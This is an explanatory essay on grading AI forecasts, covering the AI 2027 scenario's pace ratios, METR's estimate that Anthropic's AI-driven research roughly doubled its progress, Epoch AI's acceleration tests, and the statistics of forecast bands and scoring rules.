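Forecasters add a further bias when they grade their own predictions, because many verdicts are judgement calls. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's mid-year review of five capability predictions, includes one that AI would write, from scratch, a mathematics or theoretical computer science paper good enough for a top journal or conference. By the summer, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. The forecaster called the prediction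 ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". Because there are only five predictions, counting this one as met raises the share met by 20 percentage points.

The tracker's verdicts also leave room for judgment. Its author says that most of the scenario's capability predictions are behind, but only four of the 53 predictions are marked that way. Some late predictions may be among the 13 marked as emerging, which don't count as failures. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" even though it estimated that progress was about a month behind them. Another grader could have marked the same predictions as misses.

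Forecasters sometimes grade themselves strictly. The AI Futures Project chose the averaging method that gave its scenario the lower grade, and it kept an uplift score it considered harsh. But readers can't rely on forecasters to do this, and wanting to look strict can bias a grader, as can wanting to look right. The State of AI Report publishes a reason for every verdict, never edits the original wording of its predictions and tells readers to be suspicious of its partial hits. Outsiders can therefore regrade the predictions, which is a better safeguard than the graders' good intentions. To check a pace figure, they would also need the starting values, the weights and the predictions that the graders left out.

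## Comparing current speed with past speed

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This figure needs no forecast, because its baseline is the company's own past. For a single indicator, anyone who has both baselines can convert one kind of figure into the other:

pace against the forecast = actual speed-up over the past / predicted speed-up over the past

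If AI is progressing at twice its old speed and the forecaster expected 2.5 times that speed by now, the pace is 2/2.5 = 0.8. AI progress can therefore accelerate and still be behind schedule. AI 2027 depicts AI progress speeding up from early 2026 onwards, so progress that stayed at its old speed would fall further behind the scenario every month.

### Turning points into months

Claims such as "two years of progress in one" express a gain as the time it would once have taken. On an index like the ECI, where the old trend is roughly a straight line, the conversion is a division:

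years of past progress = points gained / points per year on the old trend

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's own version of the index. Two unreleased models score 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. At the recent trend of about 29 points a year, that gap equals three weeks of progress. If Anthropic's scores used to rise about half as fast, at 15 points a year, the same gap equals almost six weeks of progress at the old rate.

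The result depends heavily on where the old trend starts and stops. Suppose an index rises 10 points in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026:

| Baseline | Old rate, points per year | Speed-up in 2026 | Past progress made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 only | 10 | 3x | 3 years |
| 2024 and 2025 | 15 | 2x | 2 years |
| 2025 only | 20 | 1.5x | 1.5 years |

None of these is wrong, but "twice as fast" means little without the dates of the baseline.

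For time horizons, the ratio of current to past speed uses doublings instead of points. If the doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half, progress is twice as fast, even though yearly growth rises from 3.3-fold to almost 11-fold.

An industry-wide trend can also steepen when no company in it has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. It puts the leading companies' combined growth at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at 3–4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. If two hypothetical companies started with revenues of 10 and 1 and grew steadily at 3.5x and 10x a year, their combined revenue would grow 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third.

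### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated across the industry. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, its mathematics index, and a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each, where y is the measure and t is time in years:

| Curve | Formula or description |
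|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with an optional bend | The data decide whether there is a bend, and where |
| Slowly steepening line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

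A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even when it predicts badly. So Epoch AI fitted each curve only to the early data, measured how far its predictions fell from later results, then added one more observation and repeated. For the ECI, the first round used data up to June 2024. The main score was the typical error over the following six months.

Epoch AI also left out single models or blocks of data to see whether another curve would then rank first. It ran the test on daily values interpolated between record-setting models, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise seem to be progressing faster.

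In data since 2023, progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics clearly accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could establish that progress accelerated but not the exact size or shape of the acceleration.

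WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that benchmark, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three results that did show acceleration come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can train on them directly.

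The speed-up that Epoch AI found began in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to contribute much to research. An acceleration alone is therefore not evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Researchers would need information from inside a company to show that it is.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had access to internal information at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

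In the main measurement, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that ratio, a year's gain would have taken 1.9 years at the old rate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's version of the comparison, in which the past year's progress on benchmarks equals the progress from October 2023 to October 2025.

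METR's overall judgement is slightly different. Most of the staff on the project concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though some disagreed. The majority would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. That range is wider than the interval for the AECI because it also covers doubts about what the index measures and how to interpret the other evidence.

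METR attributes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", to Anthropic's use of AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Researchers told METR that AI mostly helps them with their work and rarely makes advances by itself. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the next twelve months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

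The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier to train on and to score than open-ended work. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9x to about 1.5x (1.9/1.25). The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

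Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. That may be a good reason for the redactions, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%, whereas they can at least examine the published AECI scores behind the 1.9x.

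### From 2x to five months ahead

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to find the corresponding date in the AI 2027 scenario. They first had to separate AI's contribution from everything else that had sped Anthropic up, because the scenario's figures for research progress include only speed-ups from AI.

If total progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, there are two simple ways to split it. One is to take 80% of the increase, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8x. The other treats AI and the remaining causes as factors that multiply:

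2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15 = 2

Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven acceleration at 1.7x, which fits the second method. Both of METR's inputs are uncertain, and the same formula shows how much they matter:

| Total speed-up | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x |

The next step is to find when AI speeds up overall progress by 1.7x in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues place this five months later than it happened in reality, so around spring 2027, close to when the superhuman coder arrives.

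This second step is more fragile than it looks, because the scenario gives its speed-ups for algorithmic progress alone, which is only about half of AI progress. If AI makes algorithmic progress A times as fast and leaves the growth of computing power unchanged, overall progress speeds up by

0.5 × A + 0.5

The scenario has A at 1.5 in early 2026 and at 4 in March 2027, which the half-and-half split converts to 1.25x and 2.5x overall. If the part above 1 grows exponentially between those dates, the overall figure passes 1.7x in about September 2026. By this rough conversion, Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was close to schedule or slightly behind, rather than five months ahead. A five-month lead requires a fourfold speed-up in algorithms to raise overall progress by much less than the half-and-half split implies. The lead depends on the conversion as well as on METR's estimates, so anyone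 who quotes it should say which curve it refers to.

### Faster progress and faster staff

Making staff 1.7x as productive would speed up overall progress by much less than 1.7x, because they would have no extra computing power for experiments and better algorithms are only part of progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a useful definition of staff productivity, called serial labour acceleration. AI provides a 4x acceleration if the company would be just as happy without AI but with technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

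A simple model connects this to overall progress. Suppose that speeding up staff by a factor L, with the same computing power for experiments, speeds up algorithmic progress by √L. The square root is an illustrative assumption, and the half-and-half formula does the rest:

| Staff speed | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.15x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.7x |
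| 12x | 3.5x | 2.2x |

In this model, staff would have to work almost six times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If they worked 1.7 times as fast, overall progress would speed up by only about 15%.

The available estimates of staff speed fall on both sides of 5.8x. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Although coding is only part of research, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

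The 12x answers from Anthropic's Slack polls are at the other end of the range, and METR considers them very weak evidence. They were double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two estimates are too far apart to confirm the 1.7x, but they don't rule it out.

### How 75% and five months ahead fit together

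In August, the AI Futures Project put reality at about 75% of the scenario's pace, and three months later it reported a five-month lead. These figures don't imply a sudden jump in AI progress, because the 75% averages many indicators since April 2025, while the lead concerns a single rate in autumn 2026. In one run of their model, Lifland and colleagues assume an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026 and 1.7x in November. Most of the speedup would have come after May, so it would barely affect an average that started in April 2025.

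A time ratio puts the two figures on the same scale. About 19 months passed between the scenario's publication and 10 November 2026. With a lead of five months, the AI-driven acceleration had reached the level that the scenario predicted for month 24, so its time ratio is 24/19, or about 1.26. If five other categories were still at an average of 0.75 and each category had equal weight, the total would be

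(5 × 0.75 + 1.26) / 6 ≈ 0.84

The whole scenario would then be at 84% of the predicted pace, even though its most important indicator was five months ahead.

A plain average understates how much a five-month lead in AI-driven research matters for the future. In the scenario, AI-driven research speeds up everything else from 2027 on, while revenue and public attention have much less influence on the timing. But a lead in this one indicator doesn't bring the rest of the scenario forward by five months, because the later stages also need the computing power and other capabilities that the scenario predicts for those dates.

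### New progress and new evidence

Part of the change between August and November was in what forecasters knew, not in AI itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

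METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration already under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The AI Futures Project made its August estimate without the private data, so some of the acceleration that surprised it in November was already under way in the summer.

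A forecaster can separate an actual change in speed from a correction to an earlier estimate by using new evidence to re-estimate the speed at the earlier date. Suppose a forecaster believed in August that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x, then learned in November that the figure was now 1.7x and had been 1.2x in May. If the part above 1 grew exponentially from May to November, the August value was about 1.37x. Of the total revision of 0.5, 0.33 is the increase since August and 0.17 corrects the August estimate. A forecaster who treated the whole 0.5 as three months of increase would extrapolate much too steeply.

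Some of the progress is certainly new. Anthropic finished training two of the three unreleased models in METR's study between August and October. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x by November.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The most serious doubt is about late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the industry's best ECI scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but show a similar one in late 2025, after which Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

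On this reading, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, so the industry did not become four times as fast. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 acceleration to AI agents, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should attribute Anthropic's to them. Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up.

The late start explains the timing of the 2025 change well, and METR accepts that causes other than AI were important then. But METR's 80% figure refers to October 2026, and AI could have become the main cause by that time. The evidence for this shift is mostly redacted. If reasoning training accounts for a lasting factor of 1.5 in the twofold speed-up, AI and all other causes together account for only the remaining 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33x.

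Other inputs may also have grown faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, though they leave AI's share open. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, revealing only that it was not AI.

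A one-off jump may also explain part of the 1.9x. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the models before it, and a line fitted through such a jump will be too steep. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change of slope, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. A substantial acceleration therefore remains after accounting for the jump.

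If Anthropic simply adopted reasoning training late, its scores should follow a steeper but straight line from late 2025 onwards, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if AI is increasingly speeding up research. dprkay guesses that the speed-up was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently, which would favour AI as the cause. The error bars on the scores are still wide enough to fit either a straight line or a curve.

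## Reading one figure against the forecast's uncertainty

A pace of 0.65x means that AI has moved more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so if AI had kept exactly to those medians, its pace against the scenario would still have been below 1x. The 0.65x figure alone therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were too optimistic about the speed of AI.

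### The scenario's place in its authors' forecasts

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening, while the mode is the most likely date. For AI milestones the mode is usually earlier than the median, because an event can arrive only a few years early but may arrive decades late.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, divides progress toward the Superhuman Coder into steps and gives a range for each. For the step of making AI coders fast and cheap enough, Lifland's 80% range is 1 to 48 months of progress at the 2024 rate. He used a lognormal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of the time. Its median is 6.9 months, but its mode, the most likely length, is about three weeks. A scenario that gave every step its most likely length would be far faster than one that used the medians.

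In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained that the team chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but 2027 was still near the team's most likely year, and shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Alexander subtitled the launch post at Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

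Lifland has put the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he gave AI about a 20% chance of moving at least that fast. The same scenario is at roughly his 20th percentile for arrival date, so anyone who quotes a percentile should say whether it refers to speed or dates.

The scenario reaches the Superhuman Coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Comparing those 23 months with a later median gives a median-equivalent ratio, the constant pace at which the milestone would arrive exactly on the forecaster's median date:

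median-equivalent ratio = months to the milestone on the path / months to the forecaster's median date

These are the ratios for the forecasts of April 2025, with a bare year read as the middle of that year:

| Forecast | Median for the Superhuman Coder (80% interval) | Months after publication | Median-equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's model, time-horizon version | 2027 (2025–2039) | 27 | 0.85 |
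| Jurkovic, overall view | 2028 (2026–2040) | 39 | 0.59 |
| Lifland's model, benchmarks-and-gaps version | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 44 | 0.52 |
| Lifland, overall view | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 63 | 0.37 |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) | 99 | 0.23 |

The time-horizon version extends METR's trend until AI can handle long enough tasks. The benchmarks-and-gaps version estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks, then adds time for everything those tasks leave out.

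A constant pace of 0.65x is faster than every forecast in the table except the time-horizon version. At that pace, the Superhuman Coder would arrive in March 2028, more than two years before Lifland's median. Interpolating between his 20th percentile and his median puts that date at about his 30th percentile for arrival, or the 70th for speed, so 0.65x is slightly fast but unsurprising under his forecast.

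Kokotajlo's expectations were closer to the scenario. In April 2025 his median for AGI was 2028, and in the scenario AI passes human level around mid-2027. His median-equivalent ratio is therefore about 27 months / 39 months = 0.69, so a pace of 0.65x is close to what he expected.

All these conversions assume that a forecaster with a later date expects everything to go proportionally more slowly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives this some support, since people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But it also notes that forecasters can agree about future scores and disagree about how much high scores matter, and describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

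Under Lifland's parameters, the date of the Superhuman Coder milestone could vary by more than five years even if time horizons followed the predicted path perfectly. His median estimate was that a Superhuman Coder would need an 80% time horizon of ten years, but his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, a range of almost 14 doublings. At his median doubling time of 4.5 months, AI would take more than five years to cover that range.

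A forecaster whose median is late for this reason would still expect time horizons to keep pace with the scenario, so 0.65x would be slower than they expected. The 0.37 in the table is therefore the most generous standard for judging Lifland. It is better suited to judging predictions about the milestone than predictions about test scores in 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, respondents to the AI 2025 survey also expected more progress than AI made, so the scenario's prediction there was a real miss.

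### Why the authors' dates still moved later in 2025

If AI was moving faster than the medians implied, the authors might have been expected to bring their dates forward. They did the opposite. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their medians for AGI, here in the stricter sense of AI that matches top human experts:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
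|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Slow progress was part of the reason. Kokotajlo wrote in November that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". Lifland's change in July followed corrections to the timelines model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

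The rebuilt forecasting model had a larger effect. With every parameter at its median, the faster variant of the old time-horizon model reached the Superhuman Coder in January 2027, and the new model reaches it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
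| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other parameters | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted with its median parameters. Most of the rest came from the forecasters changing their minds about how progress works, which they could have done without any new measurements.

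The new date also shows why the whole scenario shouldn't be stretched by one factor. December 2031 is 80 months after publication, so a Superhuman Coder arriving then would mean an average pace of 23/80, or 0.29x, less than half the pace measured in 2025. The model can combine a moderate delay now with a very long one later because, in it, inputs grow more slowly and AI gives less help along the way.

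The AI Futures Project made a similar adjustment to its 65% figure. If the pace stayed at 65%, the scenario's takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would start in late 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the start to mid-2028.

The pace can also rise. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The latest published grade at that time was still 65%. After METR's November study of Anthropic, the project shortened its timelines again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction but warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates greatly.

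Some press coverage made the 2025 shift in forecasts look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project complains that The Guardian and other papers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the date the new model gives when every parameter is set to its median. That date is not a mode, and it may not be the median of the model's runs. A fair comparison is between the old median and the new one, for the same forecaster and milestone.

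### A forecast band for one date

A forecast band is a range that a forecaster expects to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The forecast percentile is the probability the forecaster gave to values below the actual outcome. If a result is at the 20th percentile, the forecaster had given a 20% chance to anything lower.

Cotra published a forecast in early 2026 that shows how to turn a band into pace ratios. The longest measured 50% time horizon was then about five hours. For the end of the year, Cotra's median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was about 15 hours. Going from 5 to 24 hours takes 2.26 doublings, and going from 5 to 15 takes 1.58. A result of 15 hours would therefore have a gain ratio in logarithms of

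1.58 / 2.26 = 0.70

Cotra thought there was about a one-in-five chance of a pace ratio of 0.70 or less, so a result that low would have been weak evidence that her forecast was too fast. If her uncertainty was symmetrical in doublings, her 80th percentile was about 38 hours, a ratio of 1.30. METR's estimate of about a working week for recent models in November 2026 is close to that 80th percentile, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

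### How the band changes with time

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for how fast such a band should widen. They studied the falling costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, but the formula applies equally well to a time horizon or any other indicator that grows roughly exponentially.

Let y be the logarithm of the indicator. Each year it changes by a steady amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

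yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation K, and y follows a random walk with drift. A bad year lowers y permanently, because nothing in the equation pulls it back to its old trend line.

The forecaster doesn't know μ, so they estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes. Call that estimate μ̂. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus μ̂τ, and its error has two parts:

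error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The variance of the shocks adds up to K²τ. The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the error in that average by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The total variance is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a forecaster expects two doublings a year, the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and the forecast uses six years of data. After six months, the standard deviation of the error is

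0.5 × √(0.5 + 0.5²/6) ≈ 0.37 doublings

The forecaster predicted one doubling by then, so the gain ratio in logarithms, and with it the time ratio, also has a standard deviation of about 0.37. In general, dividing the error by the predicted gain gives

standard deviation of the ratio = (K / μ̂) × √(1/τ + 1/m)

| Time since the forecast | Predicted doublings | Standard deviation in doublings | Standard deviation of the ratio | 80% band for the ratio | Forecast percentile of a ratio of 0.8 |
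|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53–1.47 | 29th |
| 1 year | 2 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.65–1.35 | 23rd |
| 2 years | 4 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.74–1.26 | 16th |
| 4 years | 8 | 1.29 | 0.16 | 0.79–1.21 | 11th |

The forecast's uncertainty band widens over time when measured in doublings but narrows when measured as a pace ratio, because the predicted gain grows faster than the error. A ratio of 0.8 is unremarkable after six months, since a forecaster with the right model would see a result that low 29% of the time. After four years, the same ratio is close to the edge of the 80% band and deserves an explanation.

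Real bands are probably wider than these. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, each based on only five yearly changes, and comparing them with what happened. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. The fit was much better when they allowed good and bad years to come in runs. If AI forecasts have the same problem, the standard deviation of the ratio after two years is about 0.29 instead of 0.20, and a ratio of 0.8 moves from the 16th percentile to the 24th.

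The forecaster also has to estimate K, and six years of data give only a rough estimate. Farmer and Lafond account for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With six years of data, that factor is 5/3.

The example's K of 0.5 doublings may be too low. In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster-improving technologies were less predictable. Extending their two fitted curves to a technology that improves by two doublings a year gives a K of roughly 0.9 or 1.5 doublings, depending on the curve. This extrapolates beyond their data, where the fastest case, the cost of DNA sequencing, halved about 1.2 times a year. If K is 0.9, though, a correct forecaster would see a ratio of 0.8 or less about one time in five, even after ten years.

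Even a sound forecast can have a wide uncertainty band, as one for solar panels shows. Panel costs had fallen by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data, but they still gave a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. That would be a gain ratio of zero or less after 17 years.

### Bad luck or a wrong growth rate

A low ratio can come from a few bad shocks or from a wrong estimate of the growth rate. In the formula for the ratio, shocks contribute the 1/τ under the square root, and error in the estimated growth rate contributes the 1/m. In the example, shocks account for 92% of the variance after six months, 75% after two years and 50% after six years.

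The difference matters because bad luck doesn't have to continue. Suppose the indicator in the example has made 3.2 doublings after two years instead of the predicted 4, a ratio of 0.8. The forecaster now has eight years of data, with 12 doublings in the first six years and 3.2 in the last two. The new estimate of the growth rate is

(12 + 3.2) / 8 = 1.9 doublings a year

The forecaster should therefore expect future growth to be 5% slower than they first thought, not 20% slower. The indicator will still stay behind the original path, because this growth won't make up the missing 0.8 doublings.

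The growth rate is usually more uncertain in AI forecasts than in this example, because forecasters disagree about which past trend to extend. Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time of time horizons at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Measured against a path that doubles every 4.5 months, any steady pace from 0.5x to 1.8x was inside that interval. This range doesn't narrow with time, whereas it would if the uncertainty came from random shocks.

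They were also unsure how time horizons would grow. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be exponential, 45% that each doubling would be quicker than the last, and 10% that each would be slower. These probabilities don't account for any help from AI in research.

A wide range for the growth rate makes a low ratio less embarrassing for the forecaster but more informative. A forecaster who thought a nine-month doubling time was possible should take a slow year as a substantial reason to expect slower growth, whereas one who was nearly certain of 4.5 months should put it down mostly to luck.

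### A band for one date or for the whole path

Each 80% band in the example applies to a single date, so the chance that the indicator stays inside the bands throughout is lower than 80%. If a grader checks after six months and again after two years, the chance that both results fall inside their bands is about 67%. This is slightly higher than the 64% expected if the two errors were independent, because the shocks of the first six months affect both results. Every further check lowers the chance that all the results fall inside their bands.

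Someone who grades a forecast repeatedly and quotes the worst result needs a wider band. For eight quarterly checks over two years, a safe method is to divide the 20% chance of a miss by eight, which gives a 97.5% band at each date. At the two-year mark, this widens the band from 0.74–1.26 to 0.54–1.46. The wider bands are somewhat too cautious because the errors at different dates overlap, but they give at least an 80% chance that all eight results fall inside.

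A related problem affects anyone who writes a scenario. In the interview with AXRP, Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any single month the most likely outcome is that it doesn't happen, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out. Over two years, however, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

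A story built from the most likely outcome for each month would therefore contain too few surprises. Lifland says the team tried to avoid this but probably didn't go far enough. Some departures from a scenario's path are likely even if its writers understand the world well.

### What to report beside a ratio

The path's percentile should come first, with the forecaster's name and the date the percentile applies to. Suppose the forecaster in the example has a median of two doublings a year but publishes a faster path of 2.5. If AI then makes exactly two doublings a year, its ratio to the published path is 0.8, even though the forecaster's median was exactly right. The published path's percentile for speed also rises with time, from the 75th after six months to the 82nd after one year and the 89th after two, because luck is less likely to sustain the faster pace over a longer period.

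The forecast band should be for the date of the measurement, and the forecaster should publish it before the results come in. Otherwise the forecaster could too easily draw a band wide enough to include whatever happened. Graded surveys can show whether a forecaster's earlier bands were wide enough.

The grader should report measurement error separately, because it doesn't depend on how good the forecast was. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the enlarged test corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If the starting value is exact, adding an error of that size to the example raises the ratio's standard deviation from 0.37 to 0.62 after six months, but only from 0.20 to 0.24 after two years. If the forecaster estimated K from equally noisy measurements, the band already includes part of this error, and the grader shouldn't count that part twice.

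A complete statement of the example's two-year result could read: "After two years, the pace is 0.80x against the forecaster's median path. The 80% forecast band for this date was 0.74–1.26, and measurement error could move the result by about 0.16 either way."

The February figure for AI 2027 would be described as 0.65x after nine months, measured against a path near Lifland's 80th percentile for speed. The published range of 58–66% comes only from using different averages, so it represents neither the forecast's uncertainty nor the measurement error.

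## Checking whether forecast bands deserve trust

A forecaster can make almost any pace look normal by publishing a wide enough band. A pace of 0.80x falls inside an 80% band of 0.74–1.26 but well outside a band of 0.90–1.10, even if the predicted path and the measurement are the same. The best way to check a band is to look at how often outcomes fell inside the forecaster's earlier bands and how wide those bands were.

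### Coverage and scoring rules

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated bands. For n forecasts with lower limits lᵢ, upper limits uᵢ and outcomes yᵢ,

coverage = (number of forecasts with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / n

Over many questions, 80% bands should contain about 80% of the outcomes, a share called coverage. Over a few questions, luck matters a lot. With ten independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster still gets six or fewer outcomes inside the bands about 12% of the time. Coverage is also easy to game, because someone who makes eight bands extremely wide and two extremely narrow will score 80% without knowing anything about the questions.

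Scoring rules avoid this by rewarding precision as well. For yes-or-no events, the usual choice is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two components of the score, calibration and resolution. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events occur, and resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that do occur. Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave all ten a 30% chance is calibrated but scores 0.21. Another who gave 60% to five events, including the three that happened, and 0% to the rest is also calibrated, but scores 0.12 because of better resolution.

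For a quantity such as a time horizon, the equivalent is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to values up to x, y is the outcome, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be x or less?", and the integral adds these scores over every possible x. The total has the same units as the quantity being forecast. If the forecaster gives a single number, the total equals the distance between that number and the outcome.

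If the forecast is a bell curve with median μ and standard deviation σ, and z = (y − μ)/σ, the integral becomes

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

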